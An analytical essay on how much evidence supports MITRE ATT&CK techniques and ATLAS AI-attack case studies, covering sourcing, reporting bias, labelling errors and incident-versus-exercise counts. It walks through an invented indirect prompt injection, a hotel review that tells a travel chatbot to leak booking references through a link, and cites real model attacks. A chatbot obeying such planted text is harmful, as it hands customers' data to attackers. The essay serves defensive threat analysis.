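# The evidence behind MITRE ATLAS case studies and MITRE ATT&amp;CK intrusion reporting

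## The two catalogues and what counts as evidence of an attack technique

MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS are public catalogues of how attackers break into, misuse and damage computer systems. ATT&CK covers computer networks in general, including cloud services, phones and industrial controls, while ATLAS covers systems that contain artificial intelligence. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains both. The layout of ATLAS is based on that of ATT&CK, but the two catalogues rest on different mixtures of evidence. Most of ATT&CK comes from published intrusion reports, in which security firms, victims or governments describe real break-ins and hostile campaigns. Many ATLAS entries instead describe attacks that researchers carried out as demonstrations.

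### ATT&CK

ATT&CK began as an aid to MITRE's own experiments. In 2010 MITRE set up a "living lab" inside a working part of its corporate network, where one team played the intruder and another tried to detect it in the monitoring data. The catalogue's design paper, *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), explains that both teams needed a common list of what real intruders had done. The attacking team used the list to write its scenarios, and the defending team used it to measure how much they had detected. MITRE drew up the first version in September 2013, for Windows networks only, and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

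It has grown a good deal since. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the notes to the version of 13 October 2026, the part for company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The whole catalogue also profiles 182 hostile groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns. MITRE's staff curate it, relying heavily on outside contributions, and in February MITRE (2026) announced an independent advisory council to support the programme.

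ATT&CK centers on a matrix. Each column is a tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting in, staying in, stealing passwords, or carrying data out. The column lists techniques, which are general ways of achieving that aim, and many techniques are divided into more specific sub-techniques. For instance, the Credential Access column includes OS Credential Dumping, which means copying stored login details out of the operating system. In one of its sub-techniques, LSASS Memory, the attacker reads those details from the memory of the Windows process that handles logins.

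Below the sub-techniques come procedure examples, which are cited records of a particular group, campaign or piece of software using the technique. In an example from Strom and colleagues, APT28 uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into the login process and scrape its memory. Western governments tie APT28 to Russian military intelligence. The procedure example connects the technique, which is an abstraction written at MITRE, to something an attacker did.

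Defenders use the matrix mainly to decide what to look for. A security team can mark the techniques its monitoring would detect to find gaps in its coverage. It can also practice adversary emulation, in which colleagues carry out the techniques listed on one hostile group's page on the company's own network. Other teams write detection rules from the entries or use them to compare security products before buying.

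Strom and colleagues warn against treating the matrix as a checklist. ATT&CK includes the running of ipconfig, a command that displays a computer's network settings, because intruders use it to learn where they are on a network. Support staff run it too, and an alert on every use would overwhelm analysts. A team therefore has to choose which techniques to alert on, and to choose well it needs some idea of which ones it will face. *SoK*, a 2023 review of the research on ATT&CK by Roy, Panaousis and colleagues, noted a lack of studies testing how well ATT&CK supports intrusion detection in real settings. Much of the trust in ATT&CK therefore depends on where its contents come from.

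### ATLAS

In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, with eleven other organisations including IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus and the University of Toronto, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Adversarial machine learning (ML) is the study of how to fool, corrupt or steal trained models. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), the launch announcement, cites a survey of 28 businesses, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure such systems. Security analysts in particular tended to see the danger as futuristic. The partners hoped to reach them by presenting attacks on models in a form they already knew. The project also shared a contributor with ATT&CK. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), the project's first readme file, lists Blake Strom, first author of ATT&CK's design paper, among Microsoft's contributors.

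Microsoft and MITRE described the evidence behind the matrix differently. Microsoft wrote that the two organisations had vetted the listed behaviours "to be effective against production ML systems" (systems in real use). In an interview that MITRE published about the launch, its director of machine learning research, Mikel Rodriguez, spoke of threat models "grounded in real-world incidents". The standards differ because an attack can be effective against a production system without ever having had a victim. Charles Clancy, who headed MITRE Labs, was less worried about the danger, and said in the same interview that AI typically "isn't the first avenue for our adversaries".

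MITRE (2021) relaunched the matrix as ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, in June 2021. The new site had 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. An ATLAS case study breaks one attack into steps and links each step to techniques. MITRE labels a case study an incident if it records activity attributed to a real adversary, and an exercise if researchers or a red team (people who attack a system to test it) carried out the attack.

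Fourteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics in 2021 came from ATT&CK. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's data file for July 2026, also contains 14 tactics with ATT&CK counterparts and two without. Of those two, AI Model Access covers the ways of reaching a model, from using a public product that contains it to full knowledge of its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparation against a particular model, such as training a stand-in to practise on. The borrowed tactics have also changed in meaning. Persistence in ATT&CK means keeping a foothold in a network, whereas in ATLAS it often involves leaving behind poisoned training data or a manipulated model.

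MITRE began this work with a handful of partners. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits sixteen companies, including CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens, with contributing to the phase that ended in April 2026. New releases now come out monthly. The same project has begun to produce scripts that companies can use to rehearse attacks on their own chatbots.

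### Five levels of evidence

A hypothetical attack on a chatbot shows how evidence for an attack can vary. A travel company's chatbot answers customers' questions, looks up their bookings and reads hotel reviews to make recommendations. An attacker posts a review that, below some remarks about the breakfast, tells the chatbot to put the customer's booking reference into a link and offer the link as a discount. A customer who clicks on it sends the reference to the attacker. This is a prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a language model will read it, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The company, the attack and every figure in the next five paragraphs are invented.

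The attack is hypothetical at first. An engineer reads the chatbot's design and makes a good argument in a memo that a review could contain instructions for the chatbot, but she has not tried it.

University researchers then build an imitation of the chatbot from a freely available model, fill it with made-up bookings and plant the review. The model produces the hostile link in 30 of 100 test conversations. This is a laboratory result with a success rate, but the rate applies to the imitation, and the company's real chatbot may strip links out of its answers.

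A security researcher goes further and posts the review on the live site. She logs in from a second account, asks the chatbot about the hotel, clicks the link and sees her own booking reference arrive at her server. Then she removes the review and tells the company. Her demonstration on a product in use proves that the real chatbot, with whatever defences it had that day, was open to the attack. But she attacked only her own account, and she did not have to make a profit or worry about being caught.

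Suppose next that the company finds a review that no researcher planted, establishes that 212 customers' references went to an unknown server, and publishes an account. This one reported incident shows that somebody outside the company's control thought the attack was worth carrying out, at least once, against people who had not agreed to it. Security specialists say that such an attack has been used "in the wild".

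Over the following year, three security firms independently describe the same trick at an airline, a bank and a hotel chain, and the traces suggest different attackers. Another company with a similar chatbot can no longer dismiss the travel company's case as bad luck or the work of one eccentric criminal, because several adversaries have now used the trick.

Published material mixes these levels. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), which describes additions to ATLAS and other new threats, covers three of these levels within a page or two. Researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer hid ransomware inside a freely available image-recognition model, which is a laboratory result. Other researchers extracted more than 10,000 examples of training data from ChatGPT for $200 in fees, which is a demonstration on a product in use. In the ShadowRay incident,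 unknown attackers exploited a weakness in Ray, a system for running AI workloads on many machines, for seven months to steal information and mine cryptocurrency.

MITRE grades the evidence for each technique more coarsely, as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. In July 2026 it rated direct prompt injection, where the attacker types the instructions directly into the chatbot, as Realized. It rated indirect injection, the kind in the travel company's reviews, as Demonstrated.

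### Four questions about an attack

A defender reading about the chatbot may want to know whether the attack can work, whether any adversary has used it, how common it is, and what harm it did. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

| Evidence | Can it work? | Has an adversary used it? | How common is it? | What harm did it do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical attack | Plausible, untested | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
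| Laboratory result | Yes, on the test system | Unknown | Unknown | None outside the laboratory |
| Demonstration on a product in use | Yes, on that product at that time | Unknown | Unknown | Little or none, by design |
| One reported incident | Usually yes, against that victim | Yes, once | Unknown, but not zero | Whatever the victim could establish |
| Repeated use by several adversaries | Yes, in several places | Yes | Recurrent, but the rate is unknown | Known for the reported victims |

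A demonstration may well be better evidence that an attack can work than an incident is. The researcher controls the conditions, can repeat the attack and can publish the exact text of the review, while a victim has to piece events together from whatever logs it kept. An incident may even be a failed attempt, which shows that an adversary used the technique but not that the technique works.

Frequency is much harder to establish. Ten known victims might be ten of the twenty companies with such a chatbot, or ten of a million, and a collection of reports doesn't show how many companies have one. The count of victims is also incomplete, because, as Strom and colleagues observe, the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public.

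Harm also has to be judged separately from frequency. In a fact sheet on ATLAS, MITRE (2023) cites a case study in which an attack on a facial-recognition system used by a foreign tax authority led to losses of over $77 million. A defender could not infer from this single case that such attacks are frequent. Conversely, thousands of people might try to make a shop's chatbot swear and do the shop almost no harm.

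### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The invented review is an attack on AI, meaning that it targets a model, the model's data or the system built around it. In an attack with AI, the attacker uses AI as a tool against any kind of target. For example, a criminal who clones a finance director's voice to talk a clerk into a bank transfer has attacked the clerk and the company's payment rules. The attack doesn't require any AI model at the company to fail, and the company may not have one.

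Both catalogues now contain attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. ATLAS is meant for threats to AI systems, but it also lists deepfake phishing as a technique and cites the fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The October 2026 version of ATT&CK adds techniques that MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled" and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Anyone who counts "AI attacks" without separating the two kinds will overstate how often adversaries attack models, because a deepfake fraud is not evidence that chatbots leak bookings. Some attacks belong to both kinds. For example, an intruder could take over the travel company's chatbot by prompt injection and then use it to coax card numbers out of customers.

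### Demonstrations where intrusion reports are scarce

In most ATLAS exercises, somebody carried out the attack, in a laboratory or against a product in use, and recorded what happened. An exercise does not show that any adversary has done the same. MITRE is open about this. Its 2023 fact sheet describes ATLAS as resting on "real-world attack observations and realistic demonstrations", and it labels each case study as an exercise or an incident. ATT&CK also includes some demonstrations, drawn from published research by professional security testers, so the catalogues differ in the proportion of demonstrations they contain.

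The proportion still matters for what a defender may conclude. In the March 2020 revision of their paper, seven months before the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix appeared, Strom and colleagues considered applying ATT&CK's method to a field with little or no intelligence about adversaries. They wrote that the resulting catalogue might include "significant amounts of theoretical or red team-derived behaviors". They thought it could be valid and useful, but would not call it an ATT&CK model. They gave two possible reasons for the missing intelligence. Either nobody is collecting and reporting the data, or no adversaries are operating there. The record of the researchers' demonstration would be the same in both cases, but the advice for the travel company would be opposite. If criminals are already planting reviews and victims keep quiet, the demonstration is the best warning the company will get.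 If hardly anyone is trying, the company's next pound might be better spent on protecting staff passwords.

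## Published intrusion reports and how ATT&amp;CK uses them

Intrusion reports usually come from a security firm that the victim called in after a break-in, or whose software was already running on the victim's machines. The firm's analysts gather what the intruders left behind, such as malicious files, login records and traces of typed commands, then work out what happened and publish part of what they found. Reports vary a good deal in depth, even on the same campaign. Haque, Hamer and colleagues point out in *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) that one report may cover the attackers' strategic goals while another analyzes a piece of malware in detail.

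These accounts are written in ordinary prose for customers and other analysts, and MITRE's staff have to turn them into catalogue entries. A defender who relies on ATT&CK is therefore trusting both the investigators of the break-in and the MITRE staff who interpreted the report.

### From a report to a procedure example

Strom and colleagues show how the parts of ATT&CK fit together with an example in which APT28 uses Mimikatz to dump credentials from the memory of LSASS, the Windows login process. Mimikatz is a freely available program that extracts login details from Windows. Suppose the original report includes this sentence: "The intruders ran Mimikatz on a mail server and read an administrator's password from LSASS memory." This sentence is invented to illustrate MITRE's rules for handling such reports.

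A MITRE analyst must first decide whether to believe the report. Strom and colleagues list six questions for judging a source. Is it consistent with itself and with other accounts? Has it been reliable in the past? Do analysts in the field use and respect it? Does it contain spelling or grammatical errors? Is its analysis sound, meaning that it states its evidence, confidence and gaps and draws no unsupported conclusions? Do other sources corroborate it?

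They attach no scores to these questions and set no pass mark, so much depends on the analyst's judgment. Two of the six concern the source's standing, which favours an established security firm over an unknown researcher with a good find. The spelling test is a crude measure of care and probably counts against people who write in a second language. The analyst should also use the original report where possible, rather than a news story about it, and may not rely on leaked or classified material. MITRE wants readers to be able to check each citation and judge the source for themselves.

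The next step is extraction, which *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (Rahman, Basak and colleagues, 2024) divides into four operations: find the passage that describes how the attackers carried out the technique, rephrase it, cite the report's web address, and attribute the behaviour to a group or a piece of malware. In the invented sentence, the behaviour is reading a password out of LSASS memory. ATT&CK omits the mail server because it records the method rather than the particular machine.

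The analyst then maps the behaviour to a technique. The intruders wanted login details, so the tactic is Credential Access. The technique is OS Credential Dumping and the sub-technique is LSASS Memory. If the report had said only that APT28 dumped credentials, the analyst could only have mapped it to the parent technique, because Windows keeps credentials in several places. Strom and colleagues want each example listed only once, under the sub-technique if the report is specific enough and otherwise under the parent.

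Analysts should also record a technique only if the report states that the attackers used it or the attack could not have happened any other way. Strom and colleagues give the example of malware that communicates with its operators over HTTP, the standard web protocol. Web traffic normally goes through port 80, a numbered channel on the receiving machine, but intruders sometimes use another port, so assuming port 80 could put a false entry in the catalogue. The same rule applies to the Mimikatz report. Reading LSASS memory generally requires administrator rights, but an analyst should not infer that APT28 exploited a flaw to get them, because it might equally have logged in with an administrator's stolen password. The rule keeps such guesses out of the catalogue, but it also excludes some steps that really happened.

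Finally, the analyst writes the procedure example and attaches the citation. The example goes on the group's page if the intruders carried out the technique themselves, and on the program's page if a program performed it without their intervention. MITRE then links the program to the group. Readers can easily infer too much from these links. For example, Mimikatz can extract credentials in more than one way, so a report that APT28 ran it is not evidence that APT28 used every method on the Mimikatz page.

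Much reported activity has not been linked to a known group. MITRE can still use it to justify a technique, but typically cites it in the technique's description rather than among the procedure examples. A technique with no procedure examples may therefore still be based on a real intrusion.

### Four categories of evidence

The APT28 example is the simple case, in which a public report describes a known adversary using the technique. Strom and colleagues set out four categories of evidence that a technique is in use, and only one of them requires such a report:

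- Reported: public sources describe use in the wild.
- Reported, non-public: public sources show that the technique exists, while the evidence that adversaries use it is private.
- Underreported: adversaries are probably using the technique, but for some reason nobody reports it. There may be circumstantial evidence that is too sensitive to collect or share.
- Unreported: no public or private intelligence indicates that anyone is using the technique.

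The Unreported category can include newly published research that red teams use but no adversary is known to have adopted. MITRE decides such cases by how useful the technique would be and how likely adversaries are to adopt it. Strom and colleagues defend this practice by arguing that adversaries have adopted published attack research before. For underreported techniques, MITRE instead weighs the credibility of the source.

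Under these rules, ATT&CK is mostly a record of incidents. Readers can check a Reported technique by opening the citation. For the two middle categories, they have to trust MITRE's judgement of evidence they cannot see, and for an Unreported technique, the claim is a forecast. Procedure examples have stronger support because MITRE includes only those used in the wild.

MITRE's treatment of SQL injection shows most clearly how it weighs thin evidence. In this attack, an intruder types database commands into a badly written web form and the database runs them. Strom and colleagues found that intruders were known to break into public web servers this way, but that there were few reported incidents of its use inside a victim's network. They therefore described SQL injection under Exploit Public-Facing Application, the technique for attacking an internet-facing server, instead of giving it its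 own entry, which fits the evidence they had. However, when data is unavailable, their checklist for new techniques allows an analyst to ask whether a behaviour could plausibly serve a given tactic, so an entry's position in the matrix can be partly an inference.

MITRE's current guidance is stricter. *Contribute*, its instructions for people who want to send in material, rules out hypothetical techniques, "lab-only proofs of concept" and anything that only red teams have used. Contributors have to supply evidence that real adversaries used the behaviour. Taken literally, this closes the Unreported category to new entries. The ban seems fairly recent. An undated copy of the instructions on a third party's site is probably older, since it lists fewer contributors. It asks for behaviour that adversaries use in the wild but contains no explicit ban.

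MITRE has not updated all of its documents to match the ban. *Contribute* still refers readers to the design paper, with its four categories. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that incident reporting is the main source of ATT&CK's contents, but that MITRE also draws on public research into new techniques that resemble what adversaries commonly do, because such techniques "often get used in the wild quickly". This would be consistent with the ban if research now helps to describe a technique but an intrusion has to justify its inclusion, though MITRE doesn't explain it that way. The ban also covers only additions, so it gives no assurance about techniques that MITRE admitted under the looser rules.

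*From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) counts the groups linked to each of the 839 techniques and sub-techniques in the April 2024 version of ATT&CK, which covers company networks, phones and industrial systems. It finds no group for 388 of them, or 46.3%. (The paper's introduction reverses this, giving 46.3% as the share that does have a group.) The number of techniques without any procedure example must be lower, because software and campaigns supply examples too.

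Saha and colleagues presume that MITRE added the 388 techniques after seeing adversaries use them, and treat the missing links as a gap in the group profiles. That is probably right for many of them, but the Unreported category means that some may have had no known adversary when MITRE added them. Someone would have to check each technique's citations to find out which explanation applies.

### The size of the record

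ATT&CK has grown since that count, and the record in its October 2026 release covers different kinds of system unevenly. The figures in the table come from MITRE.

| Part of ATT&CK, version 20 | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Groups | Pieces of software | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise (company networks and cloud) | 227 | 479 | 178 | 842 | 57 |
| Mobile | 78 | 47 | 20 | 128 | 3 |
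| Industrial control systems | 78 | 26 | 14 | 25 | 10 |

Some groups, programs and campaigns appear in more than one row. The Enterprise part lists more hostile programs than techniques and sub-techniques combined, while the industrial part lists about one program for every four techniques. This may be because fewer adversaries attack power stations and water plants than office networks, or because fewer people monitor the controllers there.

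All this comes from a fairly small number of reports. In the April 2024 version of ATT&CK, Saha and colleagues found 930 web addresses of threat reports, on 218 different sites. They compared these with the addresses in Malpedia, an open database of malware and hostile groups, which at the time of their study listed 15,699 on 2,002 sites. The two collections had 522 addresses in common, so most of the reports in Malpedia do not appear among ATT&CK's sources. MITRE tells contributors in *Contribute* that it cannot add every group, campaign or program that somebody reports. It gives priority to commonly used behaviour with clear public references.

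The comparison with Malpedia shows that ATT&CK's editors work from a selection of reports, and that someone else could make a very different one. Malpedia's collection is larger, but it doesn't catalogue techniques, so it isn't a better record of them. Some of its thousand or so additional reports may also cover the same intrusions.

### What the reports leave out

MITRE selects from published reports, and an intrusion is reported publicly only if somebody notices it, works out what happened and decides to publish. Some incidents are discovered but kept private, and others are never discovered. *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2022), a statistical study of 115 groups and 484 pieces of malware in the catalogue, lists as a limitation that undetected techniques go unreported and are missing from its data. Stealthy techniques are especially likely to be missing. For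 example, if an intruder is good at deleting logs, an investigator's report may describe the rest of the intrusion but omit the deletion.

Delays in noticing breaches make this worse. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2022 IBM figure of 197 days for the average time a data breach goes unnoticed. By then, a company that keeps its logs for three months would have lost the record of how the intruders got in.

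Publishing a report is a business decision. Reports also advertise the security firms that write them, and a firm has more reason to write up a sophisticated foreign intelligence operation than a routine password theft. Firms also see more of the attacks on organisations that can pay them. *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2021), by Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay, examined public reporting by commercial firms and independent research centres. It concluded that commercial reporting favours high-end threats to prominent victims and neglects attacks on civil society organisations, which usually cannot afford expensive protection. An activist group that consults ATT&CK is therefore reading about attacks on banks and ministries, only some of which will resemble its own situation.

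Coverage also depends on the type of system. Strom and colleagues noted in 2018 that there were far fewer reports of persistent intrusions on Linux and Mac machines than on Windows. For those systems, MITRE was willing to accept evidence from less targeted attacks if the technique matched how persistent intruders usually behave. There was also little public intelligence on cloud intrusions, a member of the ATT&CK team said in an interview on Tripwire's *Podcast Episode 9*, and new cloud techniques came largely from "talking to folks who have visibility in that area". This is a sensible way to get unpublished information, but outsiders can't check it.

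Analysts also give groups uneven attention. In the count by Saha and colleagues, a quarter of the 152 groups had seven techniques or fewer, while the Lazarus Group, which Western governments link to North Korea, had 92. A low count doesn't show that a group is simpler, because the group may have attracted only one short report, whereas analysts have followed Lazarus for years. A company that rehearses an attack from one of the short profiles covers only the techniques that analysts happened to see.

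ATT&CK's tactics have also limited what analysts could record from intrusion reports. Until 2019 the tactics covered the steps of an intruder who wanted to steal information, but not damage. An analyst reading a report of a wiped network in 2018 could record how the intruders got in and moved around, but had no tactic for the wiping. MITRE added the Impact tactic only after targeted ransomware and disk-wiping attacks had made the omission obvious.

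*Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, by the security research firm Cyentia working with the vendor Tidal Cyber, combined 22 public sources of ATT&CK statistics from 2022 and 2023. It found that 36% of the techniques and 85% of the sub-techniques appeared in none of the sources. Firms that investigate intrusions or run their clients' security reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on data collected automatically by security products or on public information.

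That difference is hard to attribute to the attackers. An investigator who spends two weeks in a victim's network will find things that a product's alerts miss. So the absence of the 36% from the reports is weak evidence that adversaries avoid those techniques. Some may well be rare, but others may be hard to detect or too uninteresting for a report that ranks the year's leading threats.

### Errors in mapping

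A technique described in a report can still be mislabeled, because many ATT&CK entries resemble one another and two careful readers may label the same paragraph differently. Haque and colleagues tested how well software can assign the labels. They gathered 90 reports on three well-known attacks: 21 on SolarWinds, in which intruders hid a back door in updates to network-management software; 28 on XZ Utils, in which someone planted a back door in a widely used compression tool; and 41 on Log4j, a flaw in a common logging component that many attackers exploited. They left out reports that included ATT&CK identifiers, which would have given away the answers. Human annotators found 82 techniques in the remaining reports.

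They then ran 29 automated methods, from keyword rules to language models, and compared the results with the human labels. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of the method's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct labels that it found). The best F1 was 78.6% for SolarWinds and 54.9% for XZ Utils.

Up to a third of the misclassifications confused techniques with similar descriptions, and roughly four in five of those errors involved two techniques under the same tactic. This suggests that the methods often identified the attacker's goal but not the technique used to achieve it. The difference may matter a great deal to a defender, since two ways of stealing a password can require different countermeasures. A defender using the best method's labels would have identified 77.1% of the protective measures indicated by the correct labels.

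The study treats human labels as the truth, so these error rates don't measure how often MITRE's human curators err. They do show which of the catalogue's definitions are easy to confuse. Saha and colleagues searched the reports that ATT&CK cites for technique identifiers printed in the text and found more of them than MITRE had catalogued from the same reports, which hints that curators miss some. They attribute the shortfall to the labour of reading reports by hand. Part of it may be deliberate, if MITRE's analysts disagreed with a firm's own labels or found them unsupported. Either way, a technique's absence from a group's page is weak evidence that the group never used it.

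### Why counting reports does not measure frequency

People count anyway, because a defender with a limited budget wants to know which techniques are common. Rahman and colleagues made one of the most thorough attempts, using 667 reports from 2008 to 2022 that ATT&CK cites as evidence of adversaries using techniques. ATT&CK then contained 594 techniques, counting sub-techniques, and its citations link each report to the techniques it documents. They counted 10,370 documented uses, or between 15 and 16 per report.

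Nineteen of the 594 techniques made up 37.3% of all documented uses. The most prevalent was gathering information about the victim's operating system and network. Attackers usually got in by spear-phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to the recipient. Rahman and colleagues advise organisations to prioritise defences against the prevalent techniques.

They also looked for techniques that recur together. For each pair, they calculated a correlation, which is zero if the two techniques appear in the same attack as often as chance would predict and rises as they appear together more often. They found 425 statistically significant pairs and sorted the relations between the paired techniques into seven types. In some pairs, one technique follows the other, so a defender who spots the first could look for the second. In others, attackers carry out the two techniques in overlapping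 ways.

Strom and colleagues tell analysts to apply every technique that fits a behaviour, so a single action can get two labels. For example, malware that communicates by HTTP over port 8088 gets one label for the web protocol and another for the unusual port. A strong correlation between two labels may therefore reflect how analysts label behaviour as much as how attackers work.

The 19 dominant techniques raise a similar problem. They appear most often in the reports MITRE chose to cite, and a different sample changes the ranking. For instance, *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (July 2026) labels its own collection of threat reports and finds yet another order.

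| Study | What it counted | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Documented uses in 667 reports cited by ATT&CK | Gathering operating-system and network information |
| Saha and colleagues | Groups linked to each technique in ATT&CK, April 2024 | Malicious File, Ingress Tool Transfer, Spearphishing Attachment |
| Cyentia | Findings of 22 public sources, 2022–2023 | Account Discovery, Command and Scripting Interpreter, System Owner/User Discovery |
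| *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset* | Labels in a separate collection of threat reports | Ingress Tool Transfer, Data Encrypted for Impact, Obfuscated Files or Information |

Ingress Tool Transfer, which means bringing tools into the victim's network from outside, ranks high in two of the four datasets. Data Encrypted for Impact, in which ransomware locks the victim's files, ranks second in the 2026 dataset but far lower in the others. This may be because ransomware has become more common or because the 2026 dataset contains more reports about it.

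Some of the disagreement comes from how techniques are counted. Counting groups includes each group once per technique, however many reports there are about it, while counting reports gives more weight to groups that analysts write about often. The ranking also depends on whether sub-techniques are counted separately. Saha and colleagues did count them separately, and found that 69 groups used PowerShell and 60 used the Windows command shell. Both are sub-techniques of Command and Scripting Interpreter, and if counted together they might well have overtaken Malicious File, which led with 79 groups.

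Suppose, though, that everybody agreed on the sample and the method of counting. The number of reports would still depend on more than the attackers. Write it as

R = N × d × p × m

where R is the number of published, correctly labelled examples of a technique and N is the number of intrusions in which attackers used it. Of those N uses, d is the share that somebody detects, p is the share of detected uses that somebody publishes, and m is the share of published uses that an analyst labels correctly. A defender wants to know N and can see only R.

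Counting published reports can misrank techniques, as an example with invented figures shows. In one year, attackers log in with stolen passwords in 1,000 intrusions and install a bootkit, malware that loads before the operating system, in 50. Investigators detect 20% of the stolen-password logins and 40% of the bootkits. Firms publish 2% of the stolen-password cases they find, because the technique is familiar, and half of the bootkit cases, because a bootkit is a notable find. Even with perfect labelling, the public record then contains 4 examples of stolen passwords and 10 of bootkits, although attackers used stolen passwords twenty times as often.

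Nobody knows the real values of d and p for most techniques, and they probably differ from one technique to another. Large differences in R probably still reflect real differences in how many groups use a technique. If 79 groups are reported to have tricked people into opening malicious files and only one to have used an obscure technique, only an extraordinary reporting bias could have reversed the true order. But differences in reporting could easily explain why one technique ranks fifth and another fifteenth.

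### The Sightings project

MITRE has tried to get closer to N by collecting data outside the published reports. *ATT&CK Sightings*, MITRE's early description of the effort, asked organisations to report each time they saw a technique in use. It distinguished two kinds of observation. In a direct sighting of a technique, a defender observes the behaviour, such as a process reading LSASS memory. MITRE valued these sightings most because they establish that the adversary relied on the technique. In a direct sighting of malicious software, the defender finds a program like Mimikatz and infers what the attacker did, or meant to do, with it. If a filter blocked the program at the edge of the network, the sighting is evidence only of an attempt.

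The project expanded in April 2021 at the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, through which MITRE runs joint research with companies. AttackIQ's *Gaining Greater Visibility into Cybersecurity Effectiveness* (2021), a sponsor's announcement, gave the aim as detailed data on how common techniques are and which ones occur together. The observations had to come from systems in real use. The Center later reported that it and its partners had analysed over a million security events with ATT&CK labels. The partners included AttackIQ, the security company Fortinet, the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, JP Morgan Chase and Verizon Business. The Center anonymises the contributions and offers the data for free in its *Sightings Ecosystem* repository, where it asks security teams, vendors and governments to add to it.

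This largely removes p from the formula. A bank can contribute its fortieth stolen password of the year even if the theft isn't newsworthy, and anonymity removes some of the embarrassment. The detection rate d remains, because a sensor that watches for processes reading LSASS memory will produce sightings of that technique, while a technique that no sensor watches for will have none. Labelling errors also remain, and since nobody can label a million events by hand, software presumably does much of the labelling.

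A million events could also come from far fewer than a million intrusions. One infected machine that contacts its controller every few minutes could generate thousands of events, while an intruder who steals a database in one careful visit might generate three. Adding a hospital operator and a bank to a group of security vendors broadens the coverage, but the contributors are still volunteers rather than a random sample of the world's networks. A defender at a large American company can probably learn more about frequency from Sightings than from any count of published reports, but for a small charity Sightings may be little better than the reports.

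### Corroboration between reports

Corroboration between security firms is a good reply to much of this criticism. The firms compete, have different customers and sensors, and often investigate the same campaign. If three of them separately find that the intruders read LSASS memory, the finding is unlikely to be the result of one analyst's mistake or one firm's marketing. This is why corroboration is among MITRE's six questions. Because an intrusion happens only once, agreement between independent investigators is the closest thing to replication.

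Reports on the same campaign also complement one another. When Haque and colleagues pooled the techniques that each automated method found across all the reports on a campaign, F1 was about 26% higher than with single reports. Most methods stopped improving after 5 to 15 reports. The most helpful reports were long and technical, and often came from MITRE or CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

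However, that result concerns completeness. Pooling accepted a technique if a method found it in even one report, so a technique described in 20 reports counted the same as one that appeared once. Of the 82 techniques in the 90 reports, 55 appeared five times or fewer, even though the reports covered some of the most heavily documented attacks of recent years. When only a single blog post describes a campaign, there are no other reports to compare it with.

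Several reports may all depend on a single source, because firms read each other's work, analyse the same malware samples and repeat the same government advisory. Before treating the reports as independent, a reader has to find out whether each firm had its own access to a victim or its own copy of the evidence. MITRE's preference for original sources helps, but a firm can publish original analysis of a sample that other firms are analysing too.

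When the reports are independent, they can leave little doubt that an adversary used a technique. They are much less useful for estimating how often techniques are used, because independent firms can still miss the same kinds of intrusions. Ten firms that all protect large Windows networks might agree on every detail of a campaign, but their reports would not tell a water plant's operator how often intruders get into equipment like its own.

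## How much of ATLAS rests on incidents

In the July 2026 release of the ATLAS data file, which is public, MITRE labels 18 of the first 66 case studies (27%) as incidents and the other 48 as exercises. This count is partial because it covers case studies 0 to 65, and the numbering continues past that.

The proportion of ATLAS case studies that are incidents has not risen as the catalogue has grown. MITRE listed 33 case studies in September 2025, of which 10 were incidents. It added another 33 over the next ten months, of which 8 were incidents. Exercises still outnumbered incidents by more than two to one.

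### How MITRE applies the two labels

Each case study has a type field, which is either Incident or Exercise. Other fields give the actor who carried out the attack, the target and the date. Incidents normally also have a field for the reporter, whoever revealed the attack.

MITRE does not always apply the labels "incident" and "exercise" consistently. One case study concerns Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that had misconfigured its private code store so that anybody could register an account. Researchers from the security firm spiderSilk registered and found passwords and 70,000 video samples. MITRE labels this an incident, although it names the researchers as the actor and describes only what a "bad actor" could have done with the data. In another case study, which MITRE labels an exercise, a researcher set up fake company accounts on Hugging Face, a site where developers share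 AI models, and employees of the real companies asked to join. In both cases the intruder was a researcher and the targets had not agreed to take part, so both are demonstrations.

ProKYC is doubtful for a different reason. It is a deepfake tool that criminals can buy to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Researchers at Cato Networks found it on sale, and MITRE's entry describes how a buyer could use it. The sale suggests there is a market for such attacks, but the entry doesn't identify a victim. Without Clearview and ProKYC, the count of incidents falls from 18 to 16, or 24% of the 66 case studies, so incidents make up about a quarter either way.

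### The mix by year

The table sorts the first 40 case studies by the year that MITRE gives for the event.

| Year of event | Exercises | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 | 3 | 0 |
| 2020 | 6 | 4 |
| 2021 | 2 | 0 |
| 2022 | 1 | 2 |
| 2023 | 7 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 2 |
| 2025 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 11 |

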